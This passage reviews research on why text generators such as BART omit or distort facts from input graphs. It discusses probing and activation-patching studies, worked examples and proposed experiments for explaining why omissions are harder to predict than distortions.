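Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder "plays an important role" in omissions and distortions. But they acknowledge that probes reveal only correlations and that they did not intervene on the vectors.

This limitation is especially serious here because the main experiments used greedy decoding, so the encoder's vectors completely determine the text. Anyone who had the full vectors could predict every omission by running the decoder. Errors would therefore be predictable from the encoder's output even if the encoder were perfect and the decoder caused all of them. For example, the decoder might always drop the second of two places of residence, and a probe could predict that omission by learning to recognise graphs with two residences.

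The result is informative mainly because a small classifier can find more than half of the omissions from averaged vectors, without access to the decoder. This is consistent with the encoder representing some entities weakly. But it is equally consistent with the encoder representing every entity adequately, if the vectors also contain information about whether a graph is long, unusual or redundant in ways that lead the decoder to omit entities.

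The study also examined only the encoder's final output. Probing the encoder's earlier layers could show where a difference first appears, and probing the decoder could show whether the signs of an omission grow stronger toward the end of the text.

### Changing the vectors

To help separate these explanations, researchers could strengthen the representation of Turkey in the encoder's output without changing anything else, then check whether the generated text mentions Turkey. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for omissions in data-to-text generation, but two studies from 2026 made related interventions elsewhere.

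In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) studied omission in image generators, which may draw only the car when given the prompt "a photo of a car and a book". They recorded the vectors for each object's name while the model FLUX.1-Dev was forming the image. For each of the model's 1,368 attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the input, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the object would be missing. The best classifier was right 91% of the time.

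They then used this information to change the output:

1. For each head, they subtracted the average vector of objects that appeared from the average vector of objects that went missing. The difference gives a direction associated with omission.
2. While the model generated a new image, they added a multiple of this direction to the vectors for each object's name, in the 300 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

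Surprisingly, this reduced omissions. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on prompts with two to six objects, and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. The researchers attribute this to the direction marking an object as still missing, which leads the model to draw it. A second image generator, SD3.5-Medium, improved from 0.55 to 0.64.

Changing the vectors changed the omissions, which is causal evidence that the 2024 study lacks. But the parallel with BART's encoder is loose. These image generators update the prompt's vectors as the image takes shape, so the vectors can reflect what is still missing, whereas BART's encoder finishes before the decoder writes anything. A closer parallel is the decoder's attention to "Xbox" at the end of a text that had left it out.

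The other intervention concerns a decoder-only language model. Because this model has no separate encoder, researchers can ask at which positions and in which layers the information about a fact matters, rather than whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault.

Karkehabadi and colleagues examined this in Falcon-7B, using 57 of their pairs of meeting summaries. Their method, activation patching, copies vectors from one run of the model into another:

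1. Run the model on the original source and save the vectors at the position of the fact, such as "three quarters".
2. Run it on the altered source, which has "two thirds" instead, but put the saved vectors back at that position in one chosen layer.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of each summary.
4. Repeat the procedure at an unrelated position, and subtract the result.

If the vectors at that position carry the fact, restoring them should raise the average log-probability per token of the summary that includes the fact more than that of the summary that omits it. The difference was largest in the first of the 32 layers, at about 0.041. It stayed positive through the middle layers and approached zero in the last ones.

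The peak in the first layer is unsurprising because restoring the vectors there is almost the same as restoring the original words. The decline is more informative because, by the last layers, the model has apparently already passed the information on to later positions, so restoring it at its original position has little effect. The researchers caution that the result doesn't identify a unique mechanism or show where the model stores the fact.

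The experiment also does not show why models omit facts, because Falcon-7B did not write the summaries. To test this, researchers would have to patch vectors while the model writes its own text and then check whether the missing fact appears.

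## Explanations for why omissions are harder to predict

The regression on twelve data features scored 0.37 for omissions and 0.59 for distortions. Faille and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the signs of an omission are non-linear. Their data and some related studies suggest four other possible reasons, though these are inferences, not the researchers' claims: including one fact may leave less room for others, omissions may have several causes, the labels may be unreliable, and the choice of texts may have affected the features. More than one of the five explanations could be true.

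### Features that matter only in combination

A logistic regression misses any effect that appears only when two features occur together. In the invented example below, each of the four groups has 100 entities, and each percentage is the share of that group that the generator omits.

| | Not a date | Date | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurs early in the graph | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| First occurs late in the graph | 40% | 10% | 25% |
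| Both | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The generator omits a quarter of the dates and a quarter of the other entities, and position alone makes no difference either. A regression would therefore give every entity a risk of 25%. It could only mark all the entities or none, and marking all gives an F1 of 0.40. A model that combines the two features would mark the early dates and the late entities that are not dates. It would find 80 of the 100 omissions with 120 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53.

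If omissions follow patterns like this and distortions don't, a more flexible model should improve the prediction of omissions more than that of distortions. The two classifiers that Faille and colleagues trained on the encoder's vectors allow a similar comparison, because only the two-layer classifier can combine effects.

Replacing the data features with vectors, while still only adding up effects, raised the omission score by 0.23 (from 0.37 to 0.60), almost twice the 0.12 gain for distortions. Adding a second layer, which lets the classifier combine numbers, helped about equally with both errors, raising the score by 0.09 for omissions and 0.08 for distortions. Decision trees, which are well suited to combinations, did slightly worse on the vectors than the neural classifiers. These results suggest that the twelve features lack information about omissions, and that the form of the classifier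 matters less.

However, it doesn't fully refute the researchers' suggestion, because the encoder is itself a large non-linear network whose vectors may already contain useful combinations of the input's properties. A one-layer classifier could then detect a pattern such as "early date" as if it were a single feature.

Two small experiments on the published corpus could settle the question. One would train decision trees on the twelve features, and the other would give the logistic regression extra features, such as the name of the relation. If only the trees improved the omission score, the researchers would be right. An improvement from the extra features alone would mean that they had measured the wrong properties of the data.

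### Competition for room in the text

Many distortions look like failures to copy a single name or number. BART wrote "Olgaondarev" for Olga Bondareva, "Donosan Bears" for the Doosan Bears and "June 5th, 1929" for 1929-06-11. In each case it had begun to write about the right entity. Whether a fact is omitted may depend more on the rest of the graph. For example, BART might have mentioned Turkey in the Atasoy text if the graph had not also given Istanbul as a residence.

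If facts compete in this way, features that describe a whole graph can help predict whether a text will omit something, but not which entity. Suppose that every text omits exactly one of six entities. A predictor that uses only the number of triples and the graph's category can do no better than mark all six, which gives an F1 of 0.29. The regression also used some features of individual entities, such as their position and role, but it had no information about redundant facts.

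Some texts from the 2021 study by Faille and colleagues illustrate how an omission can depend on the links between facts. One graph gives the photographer Liselotte Grschebina's nationality as Israel and includes Israel's area. The text leaves out Israel and states that Grschebina "has a total area of 20769100000". Another graph connects the Acharya Institute of Technology to a national council for technical education, which is in Mumbai. The text leaves out the council and places the institute in Mumbai, just after giving the institute's address in Bangalore. In both cases, the missing entity connected two others, and the generator attached its facts to the main subject. The regression could have detected this pattern if it were common, because one of its features records whether an entity is both a subject and an object.

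The results by graph size also fit this explanation. In T5-large's texts, the risk of omission per triple rose steeply with graph size, while the risk of other errors barely changed.

Omissions may be harder to predict than distortions because they seem to depend less on the input. This would limit any predictor that sees only the input. Across 1,779 test graphs, the automatic detector reported a missing entity in 844 texts with greedy decoding and in 974 to 985 with each of the other three decoding rules. In the smaller, hand-labelled sample, the omitted entities varied more between rules than the distorted entities did.

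Faille and colleagues also capped BART's texts at 100 tokens, which could have cut off some texts about large graphs. They don't report how often this happened.

The four features most relevant to distortions all describe the graph or the entity's place in it, which counts against a sharp contrast between omissions and distortions. If distortions were simply copying failures, the length or spelling of the entity's name should have mattered more.

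BART also treats some entities differently in different texts. In the hand-labelled data, it mentions 13% of entities in some texts but omits them in others, and it mentions 14% in some texts but distorts them in others. An entity's type, length, spelling and training frequency are the same each time, so something else must explain the different outcomes. By this measure, context matters about as often for distortions as for omissions.

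An exchange experiment would be a good test of whether competition explains the gap. Researchers could replace "Turkey" with "Portugal" in the Atasoy graph and check whether BART omits the new country too. They could also move the name "Nurhan Atasoy" to a graph about someone else and check whether BART garbles it again. If the explanation is right, omissions should depend mostly on a fact's place in the graph, and distortions mostly on the name itself.

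### Several causes under one label

When Faille and colleagues examined texts with low entity scores in 2021, they found three main patterns:

- **Short output.** The text covers only part of the graph. The Grschebina text is their example. Besides Israel, it lacks the country's official language and the school where Grschebina trained.
- **Invented replacement.** The generator writes about an entity that is not in the graph and leaves out one that is. A graph about Lady Anne Monson gives dates, birthplaces and a residence. The text never names Monson and ends with "the country is the birth place of Joh Davutoglu".
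- **Degenerate text.** The output breaks down. A text about the film *Super Capers* repeats "the distributor of" five times, and never gives the film's title, its language or one of its two actors.

A single regression could fail on a mixture like this. A short text will probably keep the main subject and drop a minor detail, whereas the invented replacement in the Monson text removed the main subject. Occurring in many triples would then make an entity less likely to be omitted in one way and more likely to be omitted in another. A regression has only one weight for this feature, so the two effects could cancel out.

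The 2024 corpus contains some evidence of such a mixture. The published counts imply how many texts with an omission also have a distortion:

| Source of the graphs | Texts with an omission | Of these, also with a distortion | Omitted entities per text with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG training | 1,285 | 92 (7%) | 1.07 |
| WebNLG development | 170 | 11 (6%) | 1.04 |
| WebNLG test | 2,146 | 1,508 (70%) | 1.44 |

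When BART omitted something on graphs from its training data, it typically dropped one entity and left the other names intact. On test graphs, omissions usually occurred alongside damaged names, which looks more like a general failure to handle the input. The features that predict a single omission may be quite different from those that predict a general failure.

Priyanka and colleagues found a similar difference between newer systems. Among texts in which a judge found at least one of three faults (unsupported facts, wrong names or wrong relations), 32% to 46% of those by the two fine-tuned systems had all three, compared with 11% to 27% of those by the prompted models. They describe the typical failure of the fine-tuned systems as corruption of the whole output.

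However, the three patterns from 2021 come from the worst texts, and most omissions are less severe. In 305 of the 354 texts it flagged for the T5 system bt5, the detector reported only one missing entity. About half of its reports for this system were false alarms, but most of the real omissions were probably also single entities. Distortions also vary, including misspelt names, wrong digits and wrong states, yet the regression still predicted them fairly well.

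To test this explanation, annotators could sort the texts with omissions into intact, short, replaced and degenerate texts, and researchers could train a separate regression for each group. If mixed causes make omissions harder to predict, the scores should be clearly higher than 0.37. If the scores are all equally low, the features lack the information needed to predict any kind of omission.

### Omissions learned from training texts

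A generator may also omit facts because its training texts do. The best-studied case is the E2E collection of restaurant descriptions. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, the organisers asked crowd workers to express every attribute but didn't penalise them for skipping one. In a random sample of 50 descriptions, about 40% omitted or added information.

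Dušek and colleagues tested the effect on the generator TGen by correcting the inputs in its training data to match the human-written texts. If a text did not mention the price, for example, their script deleted the price from the input. They also made two partly corrected versions, one that fixed only missing content and one that fixed only added content. The table gives the share of slots that TGen then missed on the original test set, averaged over five runs. The last column comes from a manual check of 100 texts per version, all generated with reranking, the step in which TGen normally chooses among candidate texts.

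| Training data | Without reranking | With reranking | Missed slots in 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77% | 4.11% | 22 |
| Only added content corrected | 13.08% | 3.04% | 23 |
| Only missing content corrected | 2.26% | 0.44% | 1 |
| Both corrected | 0.56% | 0.02% | 0 |

Correcting the missing content removed most of the omissions, while correcting the added content had little effect on them. This is strong evidence that TGen learned to omit slots by training on texts that omitted them.

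The correction also raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, because descriptions that had shared an input now often had different ones. The test inputs are longer than the original training inputs, averaging 6.91 slots compared with 5.52, so more varied training might have helped even without the gain in accuracy. Dušek and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to accuracy, but accept that the corrected data also contained more complex examples.

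The same correction barely helped a second generator, SC-LSTM, which missed 18.90% of slots before the correction and 17.39% after. The researchers suspect that SC-LSTM struggled with this collection because it relies heavily on placeholders for values. Omissions can therefore persist even when the training texts contain almost none.

The mechanism probably explains little about BART's omissions in the 2024 study, because Faille and colleagues trained BART on WebNLG partly to avoid errors caused by noisy training texts.

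Omissions learned from training data might even be easier to predict than other omissions. The E2E crowd workers often left out the value "restaurant", perhaps because it seemed obvious. A generator that learned this pattern would omit the value repeatedly, and a regression with the attribute's name among its features could learn to predict those omissions.

The experiment could be repeated on WebNLG in reverse. Researchers could add a triple to, say, 10% or 20% of the training graphs and leave the texts unchanged, so that each of these texts omits a known fact. After retraining BART, they could measure how many more entities it omits and whether the regression predicts omissions better. If the added triples always had the same relation, they could also check whether BART learns to omit that relation in particular.

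### Disagreement about the labels

If annotators would label the same example differently, no predictor can match all of their labels. Faille and colleagues discuss this disagreement as a limitation of their corpus but don't use it to explain the weak result for omissions.

The two published examples affect the scores differently. Annotators can label a borderline case like "GMA Network Center" as either an omission or a distortion, which makes both harder to predict. The disagreement about Alan Shepard's 1959 selection adds noise only to the distortions, because neither annotator called the date omitted.

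Annotators were also told to count some missing information as a distortion and some as no error at all, depending on how the database divides facts into entities. In the examples they received, which Faille reproduces in a thesis, one input entity is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sc D 1963", and the text names the institute without the degree or year. The researchers labelled this a distortion because they count the partial omission of an entity as one. Under the instructions, though, "Appleton" counts as a full mention of Appleton, Wisconsin.

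Label noise could explain the gap only if the omission labels were much less reliable than the distortion labels. The published agreement figures don't separate the two. Agreement is higher when the two labels are combined, which is consistent with annotators disagreeing about which of them applies, but doesn't show which label is less reliable.

The results from the encoder's vectors are stronger evidence that label noise is not the main problem. The two-layer classifier reached 0.69 for omissions with labels from the same annotators. If the annotators marked the right number of omissions but sometimes chose the wrong entities, 63% of the marked entities would have to be wrong for a perfect predictor of the real omissions to score as low as 0.37. With labels that bad, the classifier could hardly have reached 0.69 unless it had learned to predict the annotators' mistakes.

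Researchers could test directly whether label noise explains the gap by having three people independently label the same few hundred texts. They could then report agreement separately for each kind of error and rerun the regression using only entities on which all three agreed. If noise is the explanation, the omission score should rise much more than the distortion score.

### The effect of keeping only texts with errors

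The choice of texts can also affect how useful the features look. If researchers keep only texts with an error, entities in small graphs will tend to have a higher error rate. The table shows how much higher, assuming one error per text and one more entity than triples.

| Triples | Entities | Share of entities with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% |
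| 5 | 6 | 17% |

This gives a predictor only a small advantage. With equal numbers of texts of each size, marking every entity gives an F1 of 0.40, and the best rule based on length, which marks all entities in graphs of up to three triples, gives 0.43. An effect this small can't account for the distortion score of 0.59. It would also apply to both omissions and distortions, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

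Selecting only texts that omit at least one triple could still hide a real effect of length on omissions. In T5-large's texts, the estimated risk of omitting a triple was 2.7% in graphs of two triples and 8.1% in graphs of five. These risks imply that the selected texts omit 51% of the triples in the small graphs and 24% in the large ones. If the risk had stayed at 2.7%, the share for the large graphs would be 21%, so tripling the risk barely changes it.

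Faille and colleagues say they kept only texts with at least one omission for the probing experiments. It is unclear whether they also did this for the regression, because they refer to its data by the same dataset names and don't say whether the filter applied. Faille's thesis has nearly the same wording. Their released scripts should show which texts the regression used.

If they used all the hand-labelled texts, most errors would come from graphs outside the training data, so a feature that reveals an unfamiliar graph, such as a low training frequency, would help. But it would help almost equally with omissions and distortions. Assuming six entities per text, marking every entity in the texts from the WebNLG test set and KELM as an error would score about 0.31 for omissions and 0.33 for distortions.

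The detector used to select texts for annotation fails to detect many slightly distorted names, so the distortions in the corpus may be unusually severe or come from unusually bad texts. Either could make them easier to predict. This selection should affect omissions less, because the detector checks for missing entities.

Researchers could remove both kinds of selection by rerunning the regression on a random sample of all 71,644 generated texts, once with the error-free texts and once without them. Annotators would first have to label the sampled texts that the detector did not flag. If the gap between omissions and distortions disappeared in the full sample, the choice of texts would have caused it.
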